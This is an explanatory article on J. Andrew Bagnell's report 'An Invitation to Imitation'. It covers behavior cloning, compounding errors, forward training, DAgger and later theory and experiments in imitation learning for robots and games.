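# J. Andrew Bagnell's "An Invitation to Imitation" (2015)

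## The report, its central argument and its use in teaching

*An Invitation to Imitation*, by J. Andrew Bagnell, introduces imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions from a teacher's demonstrations or corrections. The teacher is usually a person and the learner is often a robot. A driver can show a car how to stay on a road far more easily than an engineer can write rules that turn camera images into steering movements, and imitation learning is meant to exploit that difference. Carnegie Mellon University published the text in March 2015 as technical report CMU-RI-TR-15-08.

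In the abstract, Bagnell describes the work as a summary of research "from a very personal perspective". He says he wanted to draw machine learning experts into the problems that set imitation apart from the theory they already knew, and to show roboticists and people in applied artificial intelligence what tools were available. The selection reflects his personal perspective, since he co-wrote the original papers on several of the methods that the text presents at length. It is best read as a participant's account of one line of work.

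Bagnell later revised the report as a chapter of a draft textbook. The wording and examples discussed from here on come from the revised chapter, *An Invitation to Imitation* (2022), and may differ in places from the 2015 original.

### The driving problem in formal terms

Bagnell's main example is a video game in which a car has to stay on a track. A person drives the course while a program records each screenshot with the steering angle the person chose at that moment. The learner then has to produce a good steering angle for every new screenshot.

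The vocabulary for such problems comes from control theory. *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Bagnell, Boots and Choudhury, 2022), the textbook that contains the chapter, defines it at the outset. A state describes the situation so completely that knowing the past would not improve a prediction of the future. For the car, it would include position, heading and speed. A single screenshot captures only part of the state because it does not show speed. An action is what the learner chooses at each step, here a steering angle. Action a in state x leads to a next state x′ with probability p(x′ | x, a).

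A policy, written π, is the rule that picks the action. The textbook's opening chapter treats it as a map from states to actions. In the imitation chapter, Bagnell uses the word more loosely for any learned predictor that maps input features to actions. A rule that picks actions from screenshots is a policy in this looser sense.

A cost function c(x, a) gives a number for how bad it is to take action a in state x. In the game it might be 1 for every step the car spends off the track and 0 otherwise. A reward function is the same thing with the sign reversed; the textbook deals in costs because, its authors explain, "we are pessimistic academics". The horizon, T, is the number of decisions in the task. A good policy is then one that keeps the expected total cost low:

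E[ c(x₀, a₀) + c(x₁, a₁) + … + c(x_T₋₁, a_T₋₁) ]

Bagnell adds that the relevant T for the analysis is how long any one mistake can affect what follows, which may be much shorter than the task. If a car always recovers from a bad turn within twenty steps, its effective horizon is about twenty, even in a race of several thousand steps.

The most direct way to get a policy is supervised learning, which fits a rule to examples labeled with the right answers. Here the inputs are the screenshots, the right answers are the person's steering angles, and the program searches for the policy with the smallest average error on the recorded pairs. Researchers call this behavior cloning.

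People usually trust a rule beyond its training examples because they assume the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Independent means that one example does not affect which example comes next. Identically distributed means that every example, in training and in later use, comes from the same source with the same probabilities. Under this assumption, if there are enough examples and the set of candidate rules is not too rich, a low error in training implies a low error in use. A program that sorts photographs of cats from photographs of dogs can come close to meeting the assumption. Its mistake on one photograph does not change which photograph comes next.

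### Two departures from supervised learning

Driving breaks the assumption because the policy's steering angle helps to determine the next screenshot. If the learner steers slightly too far left, the next image shows the road from further left than the teacher would have been, and the learner must choose its next steering angle from there. We write d_π for the distribution of situations that arise when a policy π controls the car. The recordings come from the teacher's distribution, but the learner in use faces its own. The two distributions are the same if the learner drives exactly as the teacher does, but can differ if it doesn't. Bagnell says the classical theory "exists in a vacuum", meaning that predictions have no effect on the world that supplies the next input. When predictions do have an effect, small errors can compound, because each one takes the learner further from anything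 the teacher demonstrated.

The same problem arises outside robotics. Bagnell describes a program that labels the pixels of an image one after another, using the labels it has already assigned nearby as evidence for the next. An early wrong label becomes part of the input to later predictions, and the errors spread much as they do on the track. He credits the computer scientist Hal Daumé with the idea that such tasks are really imitation problems, with the correct labels serving as the teacher. The problem therefore depends on whether predictions affect later inputs, which they do in some ordinary supervised learning tasks as well.

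The other half of the argument is that reactive policies are poorly suited to purposeful tasks such as making a journey. A policy that turns each image straight into a steering angle may be enough to keep a car in its lane. At a fork, however, the right angle depends on the destination and on what lies beyond each branch, and the current image may show neither.

Robots that travel long distances therefore usually contain a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions with a low total cost. The textbook's basic method works backwards from the end of the task. Let V(x, t) be the lowest expected cost that the robot can still achieve from state x at time t. At the last step only the immediate cost counts. At every earlier step

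V(x, t) = min over a of { c(x, a) + E[ V(x′, t + 1) ] }

so the planner weighs what an action costs now against the situation in which it leaves the robot. Bagnell and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a maze, where each step costs 1 until the robot reaches the goal. If its moves always succeed and the horizon is long enough, V works out as the number of steps to the goal, and the robot only has to move to the neighboring cell with the lowest value. With a horizon of 1 it would compare immediate costs alone, and since every move from a cell other than the goal costs 1, it would have no reason to prefer one direction over another, even right next to the goal.

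Planning requires a cost function. In the maze it is obvious, but on open ground somebody has to decide how much worse mud is than gravel. Engineers have mostly set such numbers by hand, which Bagnell describes as difficult and time-consuming. He proposes inferring the cost function from demonstrations, a procedure known as inverse optimal control, and letting the planner choose the actions.

The claim about planning is looser than the claim about feedback, because only feedback contradicts an assumption that the standard guarantees need. A policy that took a map and a destination as inputs could in principle reproduce long-range behavior without an explicit planner. Bagnell bases his case for planning on engineering experience and on the view that a cost function carries over to new places better than a policy does. He regards the two problems as largely independent. Near the end of the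 chapter, he remarks that existing methods rarely deal with both and predicts that future ones will.

### The 2022 chapter and the 2018 survey

The revised text is chapter 6 of the textbook, which is labeled version 0.1 and dated August 2022. The book is an edited collection of lecture notes from courses taught by Bagnell at Carnegie Mellon (2010, 2011 and 2014), Byron Boots at Georgia Tech (2019) and Sanjiban Choudhury at Cornell (2022). The book states that it makes no attempt at rigor and aims for intuition, with pointers to the literature for proofs. The mathematical guarantees in the imitation chapter are therefore best read as informal statements of results that other papers prove.

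Some of the revisions are easy to see. The chapter cites work from 2016 and 2018, and its definition of the subject has changed a little. The 2015 abstract describes algorithms that "attempt to improve performance by mimicking" a teacher, while the chapter describes algorithms that improve decisions by observing demonstrations. Much of the report's text seems to remain. The chapter still contains the phrase "this article", and Bagnell still refers to what "I have discussed in this paper".

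Animesh Garg's lecture *Supervised & Imitation Learning*, part of the University of Toronto's *Topics in Robotics* (2020), is better evidence and predates the textbook draft by two years. Garg's slides on the report cover the same contrast with supervised learning, diagnosis of the driving failure and method for learning a cost function, in the same order and sometimes in nearly the same words. The central argument was evidently in place before the 2022 revision.

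Between the two versions, Bagnell also co-wrote a 179-page survey, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018). It addresses the same two audiences as the 16-page chapter in almost the same terms, but organizes the field differently. The survey's main division is by what the program learns, either the behavior itself or the hidden objective behind it, whereas *An Invitation to Imitation* is organized around what goes wrong when one treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. As a result, the survey classifies DAgger, a method in which the teacher corrects the learner's own attempts, as behavioral cloning, while Bagnell's text presents it as the solution to cloning's problems, which can confuse someone reading both.

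The survey also gives about thirty pages to trajectories, meaning particular motions such as a table tennis stroke or the tying of a knot, and to compact ways of representing them. Bagnell sets most of that work aside because, he says, methods for reproducing fixed trajectories generalize poorly to new circumstances. He concedes that the boundary is unclear, since a library of trajectories, cleverly blended, can generalize very broadly. The survey's main treatment of DAgger, which is prominent in Bagnell's text, takes up about three pages. Osa and colleagues also discuss practical questions, such as who should demonstrate and how to record the demonstrations. Someone choosing a method for a particular robot will get more from the survey, though Bagnell's chapter is shorter and has a thesis.

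### Use in courses

University teachers have assigned the report mostly as a first reading on imitation learning. Syllabuses show only that a text was assigned, not that students read it or that it changed anyone's research.

The earliest and strongest endorsement described here comes from Florian Shkurti, who taught a graduate seminar on imitation learning for robots at the University of Toronto in early 2019. His syllabus (2018) lists the report as the required background reading for week 1. Week 11 covered value alignment, the problem of giving machines objectives that match what people want, and Shkurti chose other readings for it, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The revised chapter does not discuss AI safety, and its use in the course is not evidence of Bagnell's views on the subject. In the autumn 2024 edition, *Imitation Learning for Robotics* (2024), Shkurti's opening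 lecture, *Imitation vs Supervised Learning*, drew the contrast from the underlying research papers and did not name the report.

Garg's 2020 course gave the report a full presentation in its second week, followed by a list of methods that had appeared since. Other courses have usually made it optional reading. The University of Washington did so for a lecture on 30 January 2023, listing it next to the 2018 survey and mistitled "An Invitation to Imitation Learning". Carnegie Mellon's robot learning course, 16-831, offered it as optional reading for the first imitation lecture in spring 2024 and in both semesters of 2025.

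A more theoretical course at the same university, *Algorithmic Foundations of Interactive Learning* (2025), listed the report and the DAgger paper for a session on 11 February 2025, without marking either as required or optional. Carnegie Mellon University's course notes (2025) list Bagnell as one of the three instructors, so he was assigning his own work.

These courses use the report more narrowly than its contents allow. The revised text gives about as much space to cost functions as to copying and correction, but the reading lists assign it to the opening session on imitation and omit it from the later sessions on inverse optimal control. Garg, who lectured on both halves, is the exception.

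Three syllabuses from 2026 cover the subject of "An Invitation to Imitation" but do not list the report, though three is too small a sample to show that teachers have dropped it. Georgia Tech's *Interactive Robot Learning* (2026) teaches behavior cloning and DAgger from research papers in the first week, and *Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers both in its first three sessions. Seoul National University's *Robot Learning* (2026) assigns the original papers on DAgger, maximum margin planning and maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, all co-written by Bagnell. The last two are methods for inferring a cost or reward function.

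## Why copying a teacher's actions can fail

Bagnell traces imitation learning back to ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a program that Dean Pomerleau wrote at Carnegie Mellon in the late 1980s to steer a converted Chevrolet van. ALVINN learned by behavior cloning, but Pomerleau made one important addition because he saw that copying a good driver would not be enough.

### ALVINN and the missing recoveries

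Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes the version that learned from a person. A small neural network received a camera image reduced to 30 by 32 pixels. It had five hidden units and 30 output units, which represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. While a person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour, the program repeatedly compared the network's output for the current image with the person's steering and adjusted the network to reduce the difference. After about five minutes of this training, the network steered by itself at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, for as much as half a mile.

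A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings contain no images taken from near the edge and no examples of the steering that would bring the van back. Once a small error moves the van off center, further errors can compound unchecked.

Pomerleau used software to generate the missing examples. From each camera image it made 14 more, seven shifted left and seven right in steps of 0.25 meters, and it adjusted the steering direction in each to match. The network thus trained on recoveries the driver had never performed. This worked because the geometry of a road is simple enough for a programmer to calculate both the shifted view and the right response. Neither calculation would be easy for a robot climbing over rocks.

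Pomerleau had anticipated the problem in *ALVINN*, the earlier paper that Bagnell cites for the experiment. There he trained the network on 1,200 simulated road images, without a human driver. He warned that a future version that learned from a human driver would need examples of how to return to the road center after a mistake.

### Ruling out the ordinary explanations

In Bagnell's video game, nobody gives the learner examples of recovering from mistakes. The learner uses linear regression to compute the steering angle as a weighted sum of values from a simplified screen image, and it soon drives off the road.

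The learner's failure in the game is not explained by a weak model or by overfitting, the first two causes a machine learning specialist would suspect. A weighted sum of pixel values is a crude way to represent a driver's judgment, but Bagnell writes that a linear predictor is perfectly adequate for the task. Overfitting occurs when a program fits the peculiarities of its training examples and then does badly on new ones. The usual check is to measure the error on recordings held back from training. In the game this error is close to the training error, and the learner still fails even with a very large training set.

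The held-back recordings also come from the teacher's driving, so they don't test how the policy drives elsewhere on the track. A policy can pass this check and still steer badly when the car reaches the edge of the road. To detect this problem, the check would need images from the learner's own driving, labeled by the teacher.

### How errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the damage from a learner's mistakes can grow with the square of the horizon, which is the number of steps T in a drive. The result is easiest to follow with discrete actions, such as "steer left" and "steer right", where the learner and teacher either agree or disagree. Let ε be the probability that they disagree, averaged over the T steps of the teacher's own drives, and let each step's cost lie between 0 and 1.

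Imagine two identical cars that start in the same place and meet the same chance events. The teacher drives one and the learner drives the other. As long as both choose the same actions, the cars remain in the same state. Their first disagreement must therefore happen in a state on the teacher's path, where the error rate is known. If ε₁, ε₂, …, ε_T are the error rates at the successive steps of that path, the probability of a disagreement somewhere along it is at most

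ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T = Tε

If the learner never disagrees, it pays what the teacher pays. If it does disagree, it might pay 1 at every step where the teacher would have paid nothing, so the extra cost is at most T. Writing J for expected total cost and π* for the teacher's policy, we get

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T × Tε = J(π*) + T²ε

The argument uses no information about the learner's behavior after the first disagreement. It simply assumes the worst.

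*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011), which introduced DAgger, calls this bound tight, meaning that in some problems the extra cost does grow quadratically in T, so nobody can prove a better general bound from T and ε alone. In its example, taken from the 2010 paper, the learner's expected cost is (1 − εT)J(π*) + T²ε. If the teacher's cost is zero, this equals T²ε. The learner reaches this cost, for example, if it makes all its errors at the first step, with probability Tε, and a wrong first turn incurs a cost of 1 at every step of the drive.

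A tight bound need not describe typical behavior. If a car drifts back to its lane by itself after a bad turn, it may make far fewer mistakes than the bound allows. The bound is also uninformative once ε exceeds 1/T, because the total number of mistakes cannot exceed T. Bagnell's chapter calls O(T²ε) mistakes "the best we can hope for", which is a little loose, because this is the best general guarantee and a particular cloned policy may do much better.

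In a task with T = 100 decisions and an error rate of ε = 0.001, we would expect 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 mistakes if errors had no effect on later inputs, as in sorting photographs. When errors do affect later inputs, the bound allows up to 100² × 0.001 = 10 mistakes.

An example by Matti Kääriäinen, which Ross and colleagues give in a footnote, falls between the two. The task is to predict a sequence one item at a time, with each prediction based on the one before. The expected number of mistakes is

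T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

which comes to about 4.7 here. The same formula describes a program that has to keep repeating a symbol, either 0 or 1, by copying its own previous output. If it miscopies once, every later output is wrong until it happens to miscopy again. Doubling the horizon to 200 only doubles the count for independent errors, to 0.2, but it raises Kääriäinen's count to about 17.7 and the bound to 40.

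### Forward training

The 2010 paper also describes a remedy, forward training, which trains a separate policy for each time step. The teacher first demonstrates step 1, and the program trains policy 1 on those examples. The program then uses policy 1 for step 1 of new runs and hands control to the teacher at step 2. It trains policy 2 on the teacher's responses at that step. To train policy 3, the program runs policies 1 and 2 and hands over at step 3, and so on to the end of the task.

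Each policy therefore trains on the same distribution of situations it will meet in use. If policy 1 tends to leave the car too far left, the examples for policy 2 include the teacher steering back from that position. When each policy has an error rate of ε on its own inputs, the expected number of mistakes is the sum of the T rates, or Tε. This brings the figure in the example above back to 0.1.

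Unlike before, ε here measures errors in situations that the learner reaches, which may be harder to handle than those on the teacher's path. The number of mistakes also doesn't determine how much harm they do. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over afterwards. If a single wrong turn can ruin the whole drive, u may be as large as T, and forward training then guarantees no more than plain cloning does.

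The main practical obstacle to forward training is that it needs a separate policy for each time step. A race with 5,000 steering decisions would need 5,000 policies, each trained in order on its own demonstrations. Stopping training halfway would leave no policy for the second half of the race. Forward training suits short tasks of fixed length with plenty of data, and Bagnell presents it mainly as a step towards DAgger, which trains one policy for all time steps.

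### The case for plain cloning

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the quadratic bound does not imply that cloning needs far more data on long tasks than interactive methods do. Researchers had commonly read the bound that way for more than a decade. The paper studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a policy by log(1/p) when it gives probability p to the action the teacher took. The penalty is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero.

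Their main result assumes realizability, meaning that the set of candidate policies contains the teacher's. It also assumes that the teacher is deterministic, always choosing the same action in the same state. Suppose there are N candidate policies and the learner has n complete demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's expected total reward falls short of the teacher's by at most

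8R × log(2N/δ) / n

where R is the largest possible total reward. If each step can earn up to 1, then R equals T, and the data needed for a given shortfall grow in proportion to T. With a million candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and T = 100, about 14,000 demonstrations guarantee a shortfall of no more than 1. At T = 200 the number doubles, where the older analysis would have quadrupled it. For a task with a single reward at the end, such as winning or losing, R does not grow with T, and the horizon disappears from the formula altogether.

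This requires N to stay fixed as the task gets longer, which is reasonable when the same policy is used at every time step. If each step has its own policy, the number of combinations multiplies with each added step, so log N grows with T and the quadratic dependence returns. Forward training addresses this case, where interaction can still help.

Foster and colleagues proved that, for shared policies, no interactive method can have a better guarantee than cloning that holds across all sets of policies. They constructed a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method, interactive or not, has a shortfall of at least a constant times T/n. Interactive methods may still do better than cloning on particular problems.

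#### Why both results hold

Ross and Bagnell's theorem converts a given error rate into a cost. It holds for any policy with that error rate, regardless of how the learner found the policy. Foster and colleagues study how much data a learner needs to find a good policy. They bound the probability that the learner disagrees with the teacher at any point on a complete drive, instead of using a per-step error rate.

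Suppose the data are sufficient to hold this probability to 1% and T = 100. The extra cost is then at most 0.01 × 100 = 1. The per-step error rate could be as low as 0.0001, if each bad drive contains one wrong decision, or as high as 0.01, if every decision on a bad drive is wrong. The older analysis multiplied the high rate by T², which gives a useless bound of 100. This combines two worst cases that cannot occur together, because the high rate arises when errors are concentrated on a few drives and the quadratic cost arises when each bad drive contains a single disastrous error.

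This argument also works without the logarithmic loss. Foster and colleagues show that counting disagreements works as well if all the candidate policies are deterministic and one of them fits the demonstrations perfectly. The logarithmic loss better tolerates a training program that finds only an approximate solution.

#### Walker2d and Atari

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on Walker2d, a simulation in which a stick figure learns to walk, and on the Atari game BeamRider. The teachers were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. The researchers varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards so that longer runs did not earn more in total. In Walker2d, the learner's shortfall hardly changed with the horizon. In BeamRider, it shrank slightly as the horizon grew, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more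 examples.

In two further tests, the shortfall grew with the horizon. This happened when a language model had to close a sequence of brackets correctly and, to a slight degree, in a simple driving game. Foster and colleagues attribute the growth to the teacher's policy becoming more complex as these tasks get longer, and a rough measure of network complexity supports this explanation.

The experiments confirm the theory under favorable conditions. Each learner had the same network design as its teacher, so it could represent the teacher's policy exactly, a property called realizability. This isn't guaranteed when the teacher is a human driver, who may respond to a sound, a memory of the last bend or a detail too small for a 30-by-32-pixel image. In that case, no policy that maps those images to steering angles can reproduce the driving exactly.

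### Teachers that the learner cannot match

Bagnell calls realizability "generally far too strict" and says algorithms that depend on it generally perform poorly. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that realizability matters. If the best available policy still disagrees with the teacher at some fixed rate, counting-based cloning again multiplies that rate by the horizon. The logarithmic loss keeps its advantage only under a stricter definition of closeness to the teacher's policy.

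Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, examined the unrealizable case more closely. Their main application is language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text by behavior cloning, with the training text as the teacher, and then generate text from their own predictions. They used a standard measure of the distance between a policy's complete sequences and the teacher's. Cloning with the logarithmic loss can return a policy whose squared distance is larger than the best available policy's by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the horizon.

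Rohatgi and colleagues show that the data are sufficient for a statistical method to keep the factor constant, but the method requires an impractical optimization. Any method that sums a separate loss for each step, including the losses used in interactive imitation, has a factor of at least order T in the worst case. They also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can keep the factor constant for one simple family of models.

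Interaction looks more useful here than in the realizable case. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) finds that methods limited to recorded demonstrations unavoidably incur a penalty that depends on how well the teacher's data cover the relevant behavior, while interactive methods avoid this penalty under certain structural conditions.

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, identify a different benefit of interacting with the teacher. Suppose a driver habitually passes some trees on the left and others on the right, though both routes are equally good. Cloning has to reproduce this habit, but a learner that estimates the teacher's value function needs to learn only that the routes are equally good. The value function gives the total reward to expect from each action if the teacher takes over afterwards. Their algorithm,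 OVI, succeeds whenever the learner can represent this function and can question the teacher about situations the learner itself reaches. They also proved that being able to represent the function is not enough if the learner has only recorded demonstrations.

OVI outperformed both cloning and DAgger in simulated control tasks, with the largest lead when the learner's network was much smaller than the teacher's. However, its theoretical guarantee requires a number of questions to the teacher that grows with at least the fifth power of the horizon.

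Given these results, a long horizon alone is no longer a sufficient reason to prefer interactive methods to cloning. A better reason to prefer them is still that the learner may be unable to represent its teacher's policy, which Bagnell expected to be the normal situation.

### Continuous actions

The argument of Foster and colleagues is also difficult to apply to steering, because it works only if the learned policy is unlikely to disagree with the teacher at any point during a drive. A steering angle can take any value in a range, so even an excellent policy will almost never match the teacher's angle exactly, and some disagreement during a drive is almost certain.

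Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that error can grow much faster than quadratically with the horizon. They studied systems that ought to be easy to control because the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially fast. For some problems of this kind, every smooth, deterministic policy learned from demonstrations alone has an error in use that exceeds its error on the teacher's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon.

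The proof uses two systems, each with its own teacher, and the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but would not match the demonstrations. A smooth policy that matches them makes at least one of the systems unstable, and small errors then compound. In a simulation of such a system, plain cloning eventually did worse than applying no control at all.

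This result concerns specially constructed problems, so it does not contradict the Walker2d test, which also used continuous actions. It shows that a stable system and a well-behaved teacher are not enough to make cloning safe. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that if the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

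For stable systems, there are ways to reduce this problem, some of which roboticists already use. In action chunking, the policy commits to several actions at a time without reacting to new observations in between. Chunks of four or eight actions reduced the error in the simulation, as did a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing random noise. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) gives theoretical support for chunking and for gathering more varied demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning works if the teacher keeps the system stable and the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out. Pomerleau's shifted images similarly gave the network examples from a wider strip of road than the driver had used.

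Many robots pass a policy's output to a simple controller that pushes each joint towards a target position. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) shows that the controller's adjustable settings, called gains, affect how far an error in the action grows into an error in position. A low error on held-back demonstrations is therefore an incomplete guide to whether the robot will complete its task, as it was for the driver in Bagnell's video game. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends looking for the cause of a failure in the coverage of the data, the length of the action chunks, the training choices and the shift in distribution during use, rather than in supervised learning itself.

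## Learning from the teacher's corrections

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, gathers the same kind of examples as forward training but uses them to train a single policy for the whole drive. It requires a teacher who can keep giving advice while the learner drives.

### The algorithm

DAgger has four steps:

1. The teacher drives, and the program trains a first policy on the recorded pairs of image and steering angle.
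2. The current policy drives. At each step the teacher indicates a preferred steering angle, which the program records but does not execute.
3. The program adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones.
4. It trains a new policy on the whole collection and goes back to step 2.

Suppose the first policy cuts a bend and ends up near the left edge of the track, where the teacher never drove. The teacher pushes the joystick to the right, but the joystick no longer controls the car, which continues off the track. The program still records images of the left edge paired with the instruction to steer right. In the next round, the retrained policy steers right at the edge, but it has no examples of when to stop turning, so the car swings across to the other side. The teacher signals a gentle left turn, and the program adds those pairs too. The third policy therefore trains on examples of both steering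 away from the edge and straightening up afterwards.

If the program executed the corrections, the teacher would effectively be driving, and the new images would again come from the teacher's distribution. The old pairs stay in the collection because, as Bagnell points out, a policy trained without them could lose what it learned in earlier rounds.

Ross and colleagues also let the teacher control some of the steps in early rounds, as long as the teacher's average share of steps falls towards zero as the rounds continue. They do this because the first few policies can be so poor that they spend their time in situations no later policy will encounter.

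### Why one of the policies must do well

The analysis of DAgger treats it as online learning, in which a program repeatedly commits to a choice, finds out how good it was and chooses again. Here each choice is a policy. Let ℓᵢ(π) be the average loss of policy π in the situations that arose in round i, when policy πᵢ was driving. The loss might be the rate of disagreement with the teacher. The average regret over N rounds is

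(1/N) × [ℓ₁(π₁) + … + ℓ_N(π_N)] − min over π of (1/N) × [ℓ₁(π) + … + ℓ_N(π)]

The first part scores each policy on its own drive. The second scores the single policy that fits all N drives best in hindsight. An algorithm is no-regret if the difference between the two shrinks to zero as N grows. Retraining on all the data so far is no-regret when the loss is strongly convex, as it is for linear regression with a penalty on large weights.

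If the second part is ε_N and the regret is γ_N, the policies' average loss on their own drives is ε_N + γ_N, and at least one policy is no worse than that average. For example, if the best policy in hindsight disagrees with the teacher 1% of the time and the regret is half a percentage point, some policy in the sequence disagrees with the teacher at most 1.5% of the time in the situations its own driving produces.

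According to Bagnell, either no policy in the class fits the collected data well, or the sequence contains a policy that imitates the teacher well when it drives. An engineer can tell which is true from the training error, and can respond to a high error with better image features or a richer class of policies. In plain cloning, the training error doesn't show whether the policy will drive well.

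This argument does not require the policy class to contain the teacher's policy. It also does not show that the last policy is the good one. Bagnell recommends keeping whichever policy does best in tests, or picking one at random, though he adds that the last is often good enough in practice.

### Recoverable mistakes and cliff edges

DAgger's guarantee contains the same factor u as forward training's, the most that one wrong action can cost if the teacher then takes over. Ross and colleagues prove that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, some policy in the sequence satisfies

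J(learner) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε_N + O(1)

where O(1) stands for an amount that does not grow with T. The proof assumes unlimited data in each round; with a few drives per round, their basic guarantee needs a number of rounds that grows with u²T².

In a drive of T = 1,000 steps with ε_N = 0.001, the learner makes about one wrong decision. On a wide road, a good driver might need five steps to undo a mistake, so u is about 5 and the first extra term is also 5. On a road along a cliff edge, a single wrong turn can add a cost of 1 at every remaining step, even if the teacher takes over. Both u and the extra cost can then reach 1,000, which is no better than the bound for cloning. DAgger's theoretical advantage therefore depends on the teacher being able to recover from the learner's mistakes.

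### The 2011 experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a handwriting task. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a person taught a linear controller to steer at a fixed speed around a track that floats in space. The controller used an image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels and chose a steering angle five times a second. Each round added one lap of training data, about 1,000 pairs of images and steering angles.

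Plain supervised learning did not improve with more laps of demonstration, because the laps were nearly all alike. Bagnell reports that it averaged three to four falls per lap. The policy trained with DAgger almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15, far fewer rounds than the theory requires. The game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track, so one mistake cannot ruin the rest of the lap, and u is small.

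SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning), an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, still produced about two falls per lap after 20 rounds. SMILe starts with the teacher making all the decisions and gradually hands them to a random mixture of learned policies. In this test, the first learned policy received 10% of the decisions, the second 9%, and each later one a smaller share. The finished mixture leaves out the teacher and scales up the other shares. After 20 rounds, the first policy, trained only on the teacher's own driving, still made about 11% of the decisions, while the newest made about 1.5%. Ross and colleagues blame the falls partly on the random choice between policies.

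The teacher in Super Mario Bros. was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The learner saw only features of the screen and its own recent actions, and decided which of four buttons to press. Stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. After 20 rounds of 5,000 examples each, DAgger took Mario an average of 2,980 units, or 3,030 when the planner shared control in the early rounds. Supervised learning did much worse. It often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, because the planner always jumped from a distance and so never demonstrated what to do right next to one.

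#### Handwriting as imitation

The third test was to read handwritten words one letter at a time, using each predicted letter as a clue to the next. Researchers call this structured prediction because the output has several parts that depend on one another. As in Bagnell's pixel-labeling example, the correct labels serve as the teacher.

Suppose the program misreads the "h" in "then" as a "b". Its next input is an image of an "e" together with the wrong clue "b", and the correct answer is still "e". Ordinary training always supplies the true previous letter, so the program never trains with a wrong clue. DAgger instead supplies the program's own predictions, including its mistakes. These corrections require no extra labeling, since the data set already contains the right answers.

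The data comprised about 6,600 words and 52,000 letters. Ross and colleagues trained on nine tenths of it and tested on the rest, rotating through all ten parts. Reading each letter separately gave 82% accuracy. Using the previous letter as well gave 83.6% with ordinary training and 85.5% with DAgger. The modest gain makes sense, because an earlier mistake alters only a small part of the next input. If performance is measured by the number of wrong letters, u is also at most 1, since a teacher who takes over after a mistake gets every later letter right.

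### Flying through a forest

Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) used DAgger outside simulation in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, teaching a 420-gram quadrotor to avoid trees using one forward-facing camera. The drone flew forward at a fixed speed, and a linear controller set its sideways velocity from image features, recent commands and the drone's drift. Training took three rounds in each of two areas.

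| | Sparse park | Dense forest |
|---|---|---|
| Tree density | 1 per 12 × 12 m | 1 per 3 × 3 m |
| Forward speed | about 1 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Training flights | 1 km | 1.2 km |
| Drone's distance per failure | about 50 m | about 40 m |
| Pilot's distance | over 220 m, no failures | about 80 m per failure |

Bagnell writes that the controller flew at "nearly the same effectiveness as a human pilot". That description is generous, because the pilot flew twice as far between failures in the dense forest and more than four times as far in the park. In the forest, the controller did slightly worse after the second round and then improved in the third, which shows that the newest policy is not always the best.

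In the park, 29.3% of the failures came from the camera's narrow field of view. The drone would dodge a tree, lose sight of it, turn to avoid another and hit the first one sideways. A further 31.7% involved branches and leaves that were hard to see in the image. More corrections would not have solved the field-of-view problem, because the right action depended on a tree that was no longer in the picture. This is the worse of Bagnell's two cases, in which the policies under consideration cannot fit the teacher's choices. He suggests adding memory, and the 2012 paper also suggests a wider field of view.

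Each round of flights had more examples than the last, so the results do not separate the effect of corrections from that of extra data. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) compares the two directly. Its simulated robot arm pushes objects aside to free a target, often blocking its own camera. The teacher is a program that knows where everything is, so the learner cannot always reproduce its choices.

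When trained by cloning on 26,373 labels from the teacher's own runs, the learner succeeded in 66.7% of 511 test scenes. With DAgger, which used the same number of labels from situations the learner reached, it succeeded in 87.8%. With 111,555 labels, cloning reached only 78.8%, while DAgger reached 90.7%. Most of DAgger's improvement came in the first round of corrections. The benefit was large even though the learner was a neural network, to which the 2011 proof for strongly convex losses does not apply.

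### Learning what a mistake costs

DAgger counts every disagreement with the teacher equally, which can produce perverse results when a car is driving near a cliff. Ross and Bagnell (2014) observe in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* that the teacher is easy to imitate once the car has gone over the edge, because the teacher recommends going straight from then on. A policy that drives off the cliff immediately could therefore have a low rate of disagreement.

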